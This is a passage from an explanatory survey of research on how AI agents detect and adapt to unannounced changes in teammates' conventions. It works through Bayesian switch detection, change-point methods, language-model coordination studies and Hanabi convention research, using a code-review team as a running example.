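The agent then applies Bayes's rule as before. With *h* at 0.02, the new convention still has a probability of about 0.6 per cent even after a very long run of double approvals, because each step restores a little of the probability that the evidence removes.

| | Probability of the new convention before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| First single approval | 2.6% | 17% |
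| Second single approval | 19% | 65% |

Two single approvals are now enough. Under the old convention, however, two lapses in a row have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, so a false alarm comes about once in 100 merges. Other hazard rates give other combinations of delay and false alarms:

| Hazard rate | Single approvals in a row needed, after 30 double approvals | False alarms under the old convention |
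|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | about once in 10 merges |
| 0.02 | 2 | about once in 100 merges |
| 0.001 | 4 | once in a few thousand merges |
| 0 | 22 | practically never |

Four lapses in a row would happen only about once in 10,000 merges. With a hazard rate of 0.001, however, some mixed runs, such as four lapses in five merges, also set off the alarm.

False alarms matter more when real changes are rare. If the team changes its review convention once in 1,000 merges, an agent with a hazard rate of 0.02 raises about ten false alarms for every real change. The agent can reduce this to about one false alarm in 1,000 merges by waiting until it is 90 per cent sure, which takes three single approvals in a row instead of two.

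The hazard rate is hard to set. Santarra (2016) points out in *Adapting Plans through Communication with Unknown Teammates* that exact Bayesian inference needs the probabilities of switching, which an agent in an unfamiliar team doesn't have. Santarra proposes asking teammates what they plan to do. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, let the rate vary with time. Their agent plays a series of short games. After each game, it moves its belief back towards its starting point, and it does so more strongly as the expected time of a switch approaches. In their test, the opponent changed every ten games, and the agent was set to expect a switch after about ten. Once the agent had learned the game, it earned rewards at about the same rate as one that always knew the best response. Software teams don't change their behaviour on a fixed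 schedule, but an agent might sensibly raise its hazard rate after a hectic release or when somebody new joins.

### Letting old evidence fade

RAPID, a method by Sarratt and Jhala (2015), in *RAPID*, gets a similar effect without an explicit model of switching. After each observation, the agent mixes some of its initial belief back in:

new belief = *β* × initial belief + (1 − *β*) × updated belief

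This sets a floor and a ceiling on every probability, so a type that looks unlikely can become the most probable after a few observations. With two conventions, equal starting probabilities and Bayes's rule for the update, a *β* of 0.04 gives exactly the same calculation as a hazard rate of 0.02.

Sarratt and Jhala tested RAPID in a maze game in which two "cops" must reach the same robber together. The agent has to infer which robber its partner is chasing, and the partner may switch targets. The tests covered ten combinations of a maze and a partner that switches targets. RAPID recognised the new target significantly faster than the standard Bayesian update in six of them, and the other four showed no significant difference. In one maze, RAPID needed an average of 9.5 observations, compared with 15.5 for the standard update.

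Forgetting can make an agent less accurate when its teammate hasn't changed. With a partner that never switched, RAPID identified the target correctly in 34 per cent of steps in one maze, compared with 40 per cent for the standard update, though it did better than the standard update in another maze. Sarratt and Jhala conclude that the method can be sensitive to noisy behaviour. Their *Tuning Belief Revision for Coordination with Inconsistent Teammates* (2015) is about how to adjust belief revision when observations are noisy.

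### Watching for prediction errors

An agent can also notice a change without a list of types, by checking whether its predictions have started to fail. In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2015) introduced DriftER, an algorithm that works this way in a simulated energy market. It learns a model of the opponent, records whether each prediction was right, and estimates the error rate with a confidence interval. While the model holds, the upper end of the interval should fall as data accumulate. Occasional mistakes by the opponent can push the upper end up briefly, so DriftER declares a switch only if it rises in at least *m* of the last *n* steps. DriftER then discards the model and learns a new one.

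In *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) describe a later version of DriftER that requires *n* rises in a row. They prove that it detects a switch with probability 1 − *δ* if *n* is of the order of log *δ* / log *ε*, where *ε* is the highest probability that the opponent makes a mistake or experiments at any step. Ignoring constants, if *ε* is 0.1, *n* is two when *δ* is 0.01 and three when *δ* is 0.001. The proof assumes that the opponent doesn't switch while DriftER is still learning. That assumption would fail for an agent that joined the code-review team halfway through the team's change of practice, because the agent's first model would mix the two conventions.

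An agent can also miss a switch because of its own behaviour. Two strategies may differ only in situations that the agent never brings about, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call "shadowing". Their remedy is to keep trying other actions occasionally, even after the agent has found a good policy. In the code-review team, shadowing would occur if the agent always asked two colleagues to review its changes. They would probably agree, so the agent's own merges would keep getting two approvals long after the others had stopped asking for two. The agent can avoid this without taking any risks by watching merges it had no part in.

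Some earlier methods detect a switch in behavior only when the agent's rewards change. Rizvee (2024) argues for detecting switches from observed actions alone, because relying on rewards limits these methods to settings where rewards are regular. Using actions suits a team whose review convention can change months before a faulty merge causes trouble.

### Locating the change point

A change point is the moment when the process behind a series of observations changes. If the agent can find that moment, it can ignore earlier observations and judge the new behaviour only by what came after. In the code-review example, an agent that resets to even odds at the merge where the convention changed gives the new convention odds of 8 to 1 after seeing one merge with a single approval.

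An agent can use Bayesian online change-point detection to estimate how long its teammates' current pattern of behavior has lasted. At each step, this run either continues or resets to zero, and the hazard rate sets the probability of a reset. The agent keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates it according to how well each new observation fits the earlier ones in that run.

Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, applied change-point detection to ad hoc teamwork and proposed a detector of their own. It starts from a likelihood matrix, which has a row for each type and a column for each recent step. Each cell holds the probability that the type gave to the action the agent saw. For three merges with two approvals followed by three with one, the matrix would be:

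| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old convention | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New convention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The high values move from the top row to the bottom one at the fourth merge. Ravula and colleagues treat the matrix as a small picture and train a convolutional neural network, which is widely used to recognise images, to find such breaks. The network classifies each window of recent steps as either no change or a switch from one particular type to another. With six types, there are 31 possible outputs. When the network detects a switch, the agent resets its evidence and infers the type again, starting just after the change point.

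They tested the detector in a predator-prey game on a grid. Two predators must capture the same stationary prey, and a predator that starts a capture is locked in place for the rest of the game. The teammate's type is the prey it is pursuing. If the agent guesses the type wrong, the two predators may end up locked beside different prey, and the team fails.

| Steps in the window | Change points correctly identified | Mean squared error of the estimated time |
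|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 22% | 4.2 |

The network looks for a change at the middle of the window, so with a 20-step window it detects the change about ten steps late. In a team that merges five small changes a week, a delay of ten merges would be two weeks. Still, the longest window gave the best teamwork. With windows of 14 or 10 steps, the team took longer to capture its prey than if the agent had ignored the possibility of change. When the teammate never switched, the 20-step detector did no harm, but the two shortest windows again slowed the team down.

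The Bayesian change-point detector that Ravula and colleagues used for comparison did worst when the teammate switched, and it also slowed the team down when the teammate never switched. They blame its assumption that observations between two change points come from one unchanging distribution. A predator chasing the same prey may go left at one moment and up at the next, because the best move depends on where it is. The same problem can arise with a merge log. If the team spends a week on urgent one-line fixes, single approvals may become more common even though the convention hasn't changed. The agent should therefore compare similar kinds of changes, for example by looking only at routine small ones.

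Bayesian detection can catch changes in a teammate's behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared it with other methods on two simulated robot arms that share a workspace. The partner arm might start by helping and then begin to block the other arm's path. With a hazard rate of 1 in 100, the Bayesian detector caught 58 per cent of switches within three time steps. Among the methods that weren't told the partner's type, the best, a learned belief tracker called UA-ToM, caught 86 per cent and the worst caught 30 per cent. Every method caught all the switches within five steps. All of them had the most trouble when a helper became a competitor, because helpers and competitors approach the object in much the same way.

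On average, robots with a detector had 1.11 collisions per episode after a switch, compared with 2.34 for a robot without one, a reduction of 52 per cent. Much of that benefit vanished in a longer test, where the robot without detection had 2.4 collisions after the switch and the robot using UA-ToM had 2.6. A robot using another method detected 97 per cent of switches but spent 13.4 steps dangerously close to the other arm, compared with 5.0 for the robot without detection. Recognising a change helps only if the agent then responds well, and Naik and colleagues credit UA-ToM's better results to gradual adjustment rather than an abrupt change of plan.

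### When several members shift

Ravula and colleagues state assumptions that many of these methods share: the agent has a finite list of types that includes the teammate's true type, it reasons about a single teammate, and something outside the interaction decides when that teammate switches types. None of these assumptions holds for a team that is renegotiating a convention.

The list of types is a problem because a team can invent a rule that the agent has never considered. Suppose the team now accepts one approval for small changes except in the payment code. An agent that knows only "two approvals for everything" and "one for all small changes" will keep switching between them as different files come up. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to see teammates' actions directly. Its agent identifies a team from a limited view of its surroundings, but still chooses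 only among teams it already knows. DriftER can learn an unfamiliar pattern, but needs a stable period to do so.

An agent that models each teammate separately must still decide how to combine the results. Pooling all five members' merges can lead it to a conclusion that is wrong for some of them. If all five merge equally often and two have adopted the new convention, 38 per cent of merges will have a single approval, from (2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1)/5. If three have adopted it, the figure is 52 per cent. With the likelihoods used above, the pooled evidence favours the new convention once the figure passes 42 per cent. The agent would therefore start to favour the new convention when the third member switches, although two colleagues still expect a second review.

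The agent could instead run a separate calculation for each author. Each would take longer to detect a change, because an author makes only about two of every ten merges by the team. But the agent could then check whether several authors appear to change at around the same time. With a hazard rate of 0.02, any one author gives a false signal about 1 per cent of the time. If lapses are independent, the chance that three or more of the five do so at once is about 1 in 100,000. Lapses often aren't independent, since a hectic release can make everyone careless in the same week. The hierarchical model of partners from the experiments on human groups is a compromise in which the agent also uses evidence about each author to predict what the others will do.

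A single detector for the whole team would be unwieldy. Five members with two possible conventions each make 32 combinations. If each combination counted as a type, Ravula and colleagues' network would have to choose among 993 answers. They also trained it on windows that contained at most one change, but several members might switch within the same few weeks.

Members may shift at different speeds because they learn of a change at different times. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) notes that in teams of AI agents, revising one member's plan need not inform the others or replace their assignments, and some commitments made under the old plan still hold. Its experiments therefore distinguish agents that received notice from agents that follow an outdated plan because they received none. A colleague who returns from three weeks' leave and asks for a second approval may also be uninformed rather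 than opposed to the new practice. The agent should check what each member has had a chance to see before treating their conduct as evidence against a change. If the shift is slow enough, there may be no single change point, and a rising share of single approvals across authors then describes the shift better than a date.

The assumption that switches come from outside fails if teammates respond to the agent. Barrett and colleagues measured how far the agent's actions affected its teammates' next moves and found moderate effects in robot football, but those teammates did not learn from the agent over time. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that agents built on language models can influence one another's learning through repeated play alone. A detector could therefore mistake the effects of the agent's own behaviour for independent evidence of a switch. For example, after a false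 alarm, the agent might merge its own change with one approval. A colleague takes that as a precedent and does the same, and the agent counts the colleague's merge as confirmation. Leaving its own merges out of the record only partly solves this, so the agent should also give less weight to merges by colleagues who have just seen it depart from the old practice.

### Agents built on language models

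An agent built on a language model can fail to act on a change it has recognised. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, call this the belief-action gap. They measure it as the share of decisions in which the agent correctly identifies what its partner is doing but takes an action that doesn't fit with it. Their tests use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. An agent might know that its partner has started washing dishes but still wash dishes itself because it chose that task earlier.

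Their agent combines a language model, which chooses the next task, with a separate Bayesian tracker, which estimates what the partner is doing. The tracker checks how likely the partner's latest actions were under the existing estimate before updating it. If it updated first, the new estimate could make surprising actions look likely. The agent interrupts its own task if the actions were very unlikely, provided that the old estimate was stable and confident and that the agent hasn't replanned very recently. These conditions stop it from reacting to every odd movement.

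In an open kitchen, the belief-action gap was 0.41 for an earlier language-model agent and 0.20 for the newer one. The two agents identified the partner's task with almost equal accuracy (79 and 78 per cent), so the gain came from acting on the belief. The tracker was more useful for triggering replanning than for adding information to the prompt. With one group of partners, agents averaged 1,405 points when it only triggered replanning and 1,190 when its estimate only appeared in the prompt.

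With the same partners, replanning at the right time worked better than replanning often. The full agent replanned about twice per episode and scored 1,533. Agents that replanned at fixed intervals, after certain events or on the advice of a second language model did so 43 to 169 times and scored between 1,480 and 1,510. But with another group of partners, an agent that replanned every ten steps scored 515, while the full agent scored 337.

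These partners were programs that switched between tasks such as chopping and washing, with fixed preferences among them. The experiment therefore tests how an agent responds when a teammate switches tasks, which is easier to notice than a change in the rules for doing a task. The tracker also relies on a fixed list of tasks written by hand, and Goel and colleagues have not yet tested it with human partners.

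Long interactions are a problem if the language model does the tracking itself. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs about an opponent with how Bayes's rule says they should. The models could update in roughly the right way, but got worse at it as the interaction went on. This weakness matters most late in a long record, which is when tacit changes are likely to come. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) is more favourable to language models as Bayesian learners, but the evidence it cites comes from repeated settings that do not change. A model that learns a steady pattern well may still be slow to abandon it, as was the agent that had seen 30 double approvals.

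Constant revision also works poorly when everyone keeps changing. In *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent may be adapting to behaviour its opponents have already given up. Their method tests a proposed change of strategy against saved snapshots of how opponents have played, and adopts it only if the estimated gain passes a threshold. Their agent made far fewer changes than one that revised its strategy by reflecting on its results, and it ended closer to the game's equilibrium.

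Agents may also fail to notice that they never shared a convention. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave pairs of language models a maze to solve together, with half of the map hidden from each and no agreed way of describing it. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one exchange, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row. They didn't notice the mismatch at first because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order. Stronger models tended to avoid such trouble by spelling out their coordinate system in the first message. An agent in the code-review team can't count on colleagues to do that for a rule they changed without discussing it. A small program outside the language model could keep the tally of merges by author and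 type of change, and prompt the model to reconsider when the pattern shifts.

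## What does Hanabi show about reading and relearning unwritten conventions?

An agent can notice that its colleagues behave differently without knowing what the new behaviour means. If reviewers in the code-review team start leaving a thumbs-up instead of a comment, the agent may spot the change within days and still not know whether a thumbs-up means "approved" or only "I've seen this". Researchers study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which experienced partners give hints meanings that aren't in the rules. Like the naming games, these experiments are about conventions rather than social norms.

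### What a hint can mean

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, one 5, and two of each rank in between. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a teammate's hand. The team has eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and regains one with each discard. If a player plays a card that fits no stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero under the standard rules, though some studies let the team keep its points.

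Suppose your partner tells you that one of your cards is red. The hint's literal meaning covers only the colour, but your partner can give few hints and can see whether the card goes next on the red stack. If you both expect colour hints to mark playable cards, you can play it without knowing its rank. Another pair might use the same hint to mean "keep this one". Either meaning works if both partners follow it, so the choice between them is a convention in Lewis's sense.

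### Why good players fail with strangers

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading self-play method, meaning that each agent trains with copies of itself. The agents differed only in their network design and random starting point. They averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately.

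The agents had learned private conventions. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Neither convention is better, and each agent used its own well.

Cross-play of this kind tests zero-shot coordination, in which agents must work together the first time they meet. In few-shot coordination, an agent gets a few games to adapt. A newcomer to a working team usually has a similar chance to adapt, although its colleagues may judge it on how well it coordinates at the first meeting.

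### Two ways to avoid arbitrary conventions

One remedy is to train agents not to rely on choices that a stranger could just as well make differently. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with its copy. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one they can single out without an agreement.

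Their algorithm, Other-Play, builds this reasoning into training. If *J* is the expected score, ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximises *J*(*π*¹, *π*²). Other-Play maximises the average of

*J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))

over all relabellings *φ* that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so each agent trains with its own random shuffle of them. A convention such as "blue means play your first card" then stops working, because the partner may see blue as green.

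With Other-Play, the average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play scores hardly changed. For agents that also practised predicting whether their own cards were playable, the cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

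Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". A deeper problem is that several incompatible strategies can be equally good by Other-Play's measure, and the method gives agents no consistent way to choose the same one (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*). Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but this research set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

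Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, controls how an agent interprets past actions. At level 1, the agent trains as if its partner had chosen every earlier action at random. A hint still tells the agent that a card is red, but the agent infers almost nothing from the partner's choice to give it. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them, and each later level builds on the one below. Because the levels all start from the same random player, separately trained agents should converge on the same strategy.

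These methods suit partners who have no shared history, but they can discard useful information when a group has its own conventions. If the group always pulls the third lever, an agent that insists on the tenth scores nothing, while a newcomer who watched one round could score 1 every time. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that in Hanabi, an off-belief agent did well with others of its kind but poorly with partners that had developed their conventions in self-play.

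### Measuring the convention gap

Do a partner's hints convey more than their literal content? Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, test this by comparing how often plays fail with how often they ought to fail on literal information alone. The comparison can give evidence that hints conveyed something extra, but it doesn't measure how much. For each play *i*, the researchers calculate a literal failure probability, *p̂ᵢ*. It takes into account every hint so far and every card the player can see, and treats all the deals that fit them as equally likely. The outcome *yᵢ* is 1 if the play fails and 0 if it succeeds. Over *N* plays,

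convention gap = (1/*N*) Σ *p̂ᵢ* − (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*.

In the worked example, hints have narrowed a player's card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The player's other cards have received no hints.

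| Possible card | Copies the player can't see | Fits a stack? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If a pair made 100 such plays and 10 failed, their gap on those plays would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

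Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to three collections of two-player games. Human pairs played the first set on hanab.live, a public website. The second set, games between people and AI partners, came from an earlier experiment with 228 participants. The researchers simulated the third set, games between seven rule-based programs.

| Who played the card | Plays | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
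|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AIs with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The rule-based programs mostly avoided risk. The card was certain to fit in 82 per cent of their plays, so the gap on those plays had to be zero. On plays with some literal risk, the gap was −3.5 points for the programs, +45.2 for human pairs and +25.2 for people with AI partners.

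These figures also suggest that a strictly literal agent in a human team, with three lives to protect, would probably decline many plays that would have succeeded. It would estimate an average 31 per cent risk of failure for the cards that human pairs played, although only 5 per cent of those plays failed.

The gap depends on both partners. Two of the AI partners, Full and Intentional, chose hints to get the person to take a particular action. A third, Outer, gave information the person lacked. People took similar literal risks with all three, but their plays failed 14 per cent of the time with Full, 18 per cent with Intentional and 34 per cent with Outer. The corresponding gaps were +24.1, +20.2 and +6.2 points. The difference between Outer and the other two also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different partners.

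Human and AI partnerships differed most when people played cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, 22 per cent of these plays failed, against a literal prediction of 69 per cent. With an AI partner, 84 per cent of people's plays failed, against a prediction of 72 per cent. People may have been acting on signals their AI partners had never sent. An agent that joins a new team may make the same mistake if it brings conventions from its last one.

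### Why a gap does not prove a convention

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold: the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices depend on hidden cards only through their literal content, and the player uses no information from outside the game. To check the calculation, they simulated about two million plays that met all three conditions and obtained a gap of −0.01 points. A real gap therefore shows that at least one condition fails. If the shuffle is fair and nobody has outside information, the partner's choices must have conveyed more than their literal content.

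Players can succeed more often than the literal calculation predicts without sharing a convention. A partner may tend to hint playable cards, in which case a program that always plays the cards its partner hints will beat the prediction. One such pair in the simulations beat it by 15.5 points. The same result could come from a player who reads hints as instructions, a partner who has adapted to the player's fixed habit, or a player who has learned the partner's tendencies without the partner knowing. A researcher would have to intervene, for example by swapping partners, to distinguish these explanations. Researchers using records from a public website also can't rule out that players chatted or had seen the deck before.

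A gap of zero doesn't prove that partners communicate only literally, either. An agent that plays only cards it is certain about has a gap of zero whatever its partner does. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a level-1 off-belief agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was +0.1 points, but its gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Full took risks on its own plays and had a gap of +16.9 points, but 15 per cent of those plays failed. Intentional and Outer almost never took a risk or had a play fail.

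Two participants made 53 per cent of the human plays with AI partners, but giving each person equal weight lowers the gap only from +16.4 to +14.6 points. The human pairs came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so their gap is probably near the upper end for human players. Differences between the three collections may partly reflect who played and on which platform.

Off-belief learning is a useful check because agents at different levels infer different amounts from past actions. The gap rose with each level, from +1.6 points at level 1 to +12.4 at level 2 and +21.7 at level 5. Agents above level 1 took more literal risks than the level-1 agent but failed less often. This is consistent with the gap tracking conventions, although the theory behind off-belief learning doesn't guarantee that the gap will rise with level.

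### Hints about another card

The size of a gap doesn't show which conventions a group has. In an October follow-up, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) broke the gap down by situation. The rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable accounted for three quarters of the level-5 agents' gap. Cards played immediately after such a hint had a literal failure probability of 41.1 per cent, but only 0.8 per cent failed.

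People also use this rule, with much the same success. They outperform the agents mainly when they respond to a hint about one card by playing a different one. When the hint was a colour hint, the human gap for these plays was +61.3 points, compared with +13.7 for level-5 agents. People also made such plays about nine times as often. In 193 cases, immediately after a colour hint about one card, people played another card that had never been hinted. Based on the literal content of the hints, 70 per cent of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 6 per cent did.

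The pattern matches a convention that the hanab.live community teaches as "finesse", in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another from an agreed position in the hand. Fukushima and Puphal found the same human advantage in a second collection of games from that community. They suggest that off-belief agents may be unable to learn such a hint, because the method starts from a random player, whose hints carry little information about any card beyond their literal content. General skill doesn't explain the difference, since the level-5 agents averaged 24.2 points and the people 18.5.

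An agent in a working team faces a comparable difficulty when a signal refers to one thing but calls for action on another. For example, a reviewer who comments on one file may be telling the author to fix a different one. An agent that links each comment only to the file it appears under would miss this, however many comments it had seen.

Fukushima and Puphal also tested what happens when agents lose one way of conveying meaning, by stopping level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The average score fell by only about two points, from 24.10 to 22.07, because the agents often played the same cards later. The share of plays that used an earlier hint rose from 34 to 66 per cent, and the gap on those plays nearly tripled. Banning all plays of cards known only by colour lowered the score by 5.8 points.

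Blocking any frequent play disrupts the game, so the researchers also blocked equally frequent plays at random. Blocking the single situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, and the random block lowered it by 0.27. The lost convention therefore accounts for only 0.12 points, which could be chance. But blocking the top eight situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. When only one situation is blocked, players can still convey the same meaning through the others.

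The agents in this experiment had fixed networks and could already use the alternative channels, so they weren't negotiating a new convention. Still, the result suggests that agents shouldn't judge a practice by one visible sign. If the code-review team's software began to enforce two approvals, a second colleague might approve small changes without reading them. An agent that counted approvals would conclude that the old rule had returned, even though the team still relied on one real review.

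### Learning a new partner's conventions

The agents described so far had no time to learn from an unfamiliar partner. *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2021) describes a test called Lifelong Hanabi that gives agents this time. A learner trains with five partners in turn, each with different conventions, and the researchers keep testing it with all five. They rescale the game score to run from 0 to 1.

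A learner that trained with each partner in turn ended with an average score of 0.39. Its scores with earlier partners had fallen by an average of 0.60 from their best, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Another version, which updated its network differently and practised on stored earlier games, lost only 0.05 and averaged 0.50. A short refresher with each partner raised the first learner's average from 0.39 to 0.52 but did not improve the second's.

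An agent in a changing team faces the same trade-off. If it adapts quickly and overwrites the old convention, it will not know what to do when the team goes back to two approvals, or when it works with a subgroup that never stopped asking for two. Storing each convention separately would help, if the agent can tell which one applies.

Practice with several partners also improved the learner's play with new partners. One type of learner raised its average score with 20 agents it had never played with from about 8 to 16 out of 25. As a learner practiced longer with a single partner, its scores with future partners rose at first and then fell.

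How fast an agent adapts matters too. In their later work on few-shot coordination, Nekoei and colleagues measure this with adaptation regret. If *C** is the best possible score with a partner and *Cₜ* is the agent's score in game *t*, the regret after *T* games is

*R* = *T* × *C** − E[*C*₁ + … + *C_T*],

where E denotes the expected value. For example, an agent that scores 5, 10, 15 and 20 in its first four games has a regret of 4 × 25 − 50 = 50. An agent that starts at 20 and stays there has a regret of only 20, even though it never learns anything. The measure therefore combines a good start with fast learning, and the researchers also report the scores over time to separate the two.

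All the tested agents needed millions of games to adapt well to partners trained by other methods. Off-belief agents eventually scored highest, but simple self-play agents often adapted as fast or faster at first. A software team that merges five small changes a week produces only about 260 examples a year, too few for an agent to learn a tacit change by retraining its network this way.

An agent needs fewer examples if it doesn't have to relearn the whole task. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split an agent's network into a task module, *g*, which all partners share, and a separate module, *hᵢ*, for each partner *i*. The agent multiplies their outputs to get the probability of action *a* in situation *s*:

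*πᵢ*(*a* | *s*) = *g*(*a* | *s*) × *hᵢ*(*a* | *z*) / *Zᵢ*

Here *z* is information that the task module passes on, and *Zᵢ* makes the probabilities add up to 1. During training, a penalty keeps the task module close to the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. Suppose two of four levers give a reward, and half the partners pull one and half pull the other. The task module then gives those two levers a probability of one half each and the others zero. With a new partner, the agent only has to learn which of the two to pull.

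Agents of this kind adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives in tests on lever games, a block-placing task and a small, one-colour version of Hanabi. Shih and colleagues also tested 23 pairs of people on a lever game. People carried their convention over when the task changed, so pairs coordinated better on the first attempt if the same two levers still gave a reward than if they faced a new choice.

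If a team changes a convention, such as how many approvals colleagues expect, the same separation could let an agent relearn only that convention and keep what it knows about which edits break the program. This is an inference, since the partners in these experiments did not change their conventions and the agent always knew which partner it had.

### Human-like partners and language models

Tests with real people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. These programs imitate players from hanab.live. The researchers first trained a network to predict people's moves in more than 100,000 two-player games. Programs that only imitate fail in unfamiliar positions, and the two-player versions scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of their games. The researchers then improved them through self-play,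 with a penalty for departing from human moves. This almost eliminated the zero scores, and the proxies still chose the same move as the human player 63 per cent of the time.

Every game in the training data follows the H-Group conventions, which the community publishes. They are unwritten only in the sense that the rules of Hanabi don't contain them. Players combine and adapt them within a game, so the published list only partly describes how a given partner plays.

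| Two-player agent | Average score with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner a clone of human players | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 | 0 |

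The off-belief agent did best among the challengers without any human data, although off-belief agents do poorly with self-play partners. This is plausibly because many human conventions naturally extend what a hint literally says, so an agent can work them out from the literal meaning. Self-play conventions are more arbitrary, and the agent has to learn them from examples. If so, an off-belief agent would cope better with a team that starts treating a thumbs-up as approval than with one that starts using a pineapple emoji that way.

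The high score may overstate how well the agent reads people. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones trained on human games kept the conventions people share with off-belief agents but lost the distinctively human ones, such as the finesse. If the challenge's proxies have the same weakness, an agent can score well with them without learning to read a finesse.

Describing the conventions to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, nearly doubled its two-player score. In three-player games, it made almost no difference (14.62 points with the description and 14.38 without). Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games for each version, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

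In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest current models play. The best of the 17 averaged 15 to 18 points. Models that reason at length scored above 13, and the others scored below 10. Strategic advice and instructions to calculate probabilities helped most of the reasoning models but made nearly all the others worse.

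When different language models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores that each achieved with its own copies. The self-play agents' score, by contrast, collapsed from 23.97 to 2.52. Language models learn from much of the same human text, which may give them similar ideas about what a hint means, but that doesn't guarantee they will agree with a particular group. In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points with a copy of itself but only 5.43 with the human proxies. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because the challenge gives zero to a team that loses all its lives, while Ramesh and colleagues let it keep its points.

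### Could the gap reveal a change?

None of these studies changes a convention during play. In Lifelong Hanabi, the partner changes between blocks of training, but each partner's conventions stay the same and the training procedure marks the switch. The few-shot partners are also fixed. The human proxies respond to unexpected moves within a game, but the researchers never make them adopt a new convention. Nekoei and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, coping with partners that also learn was extremely difficult for current methods.

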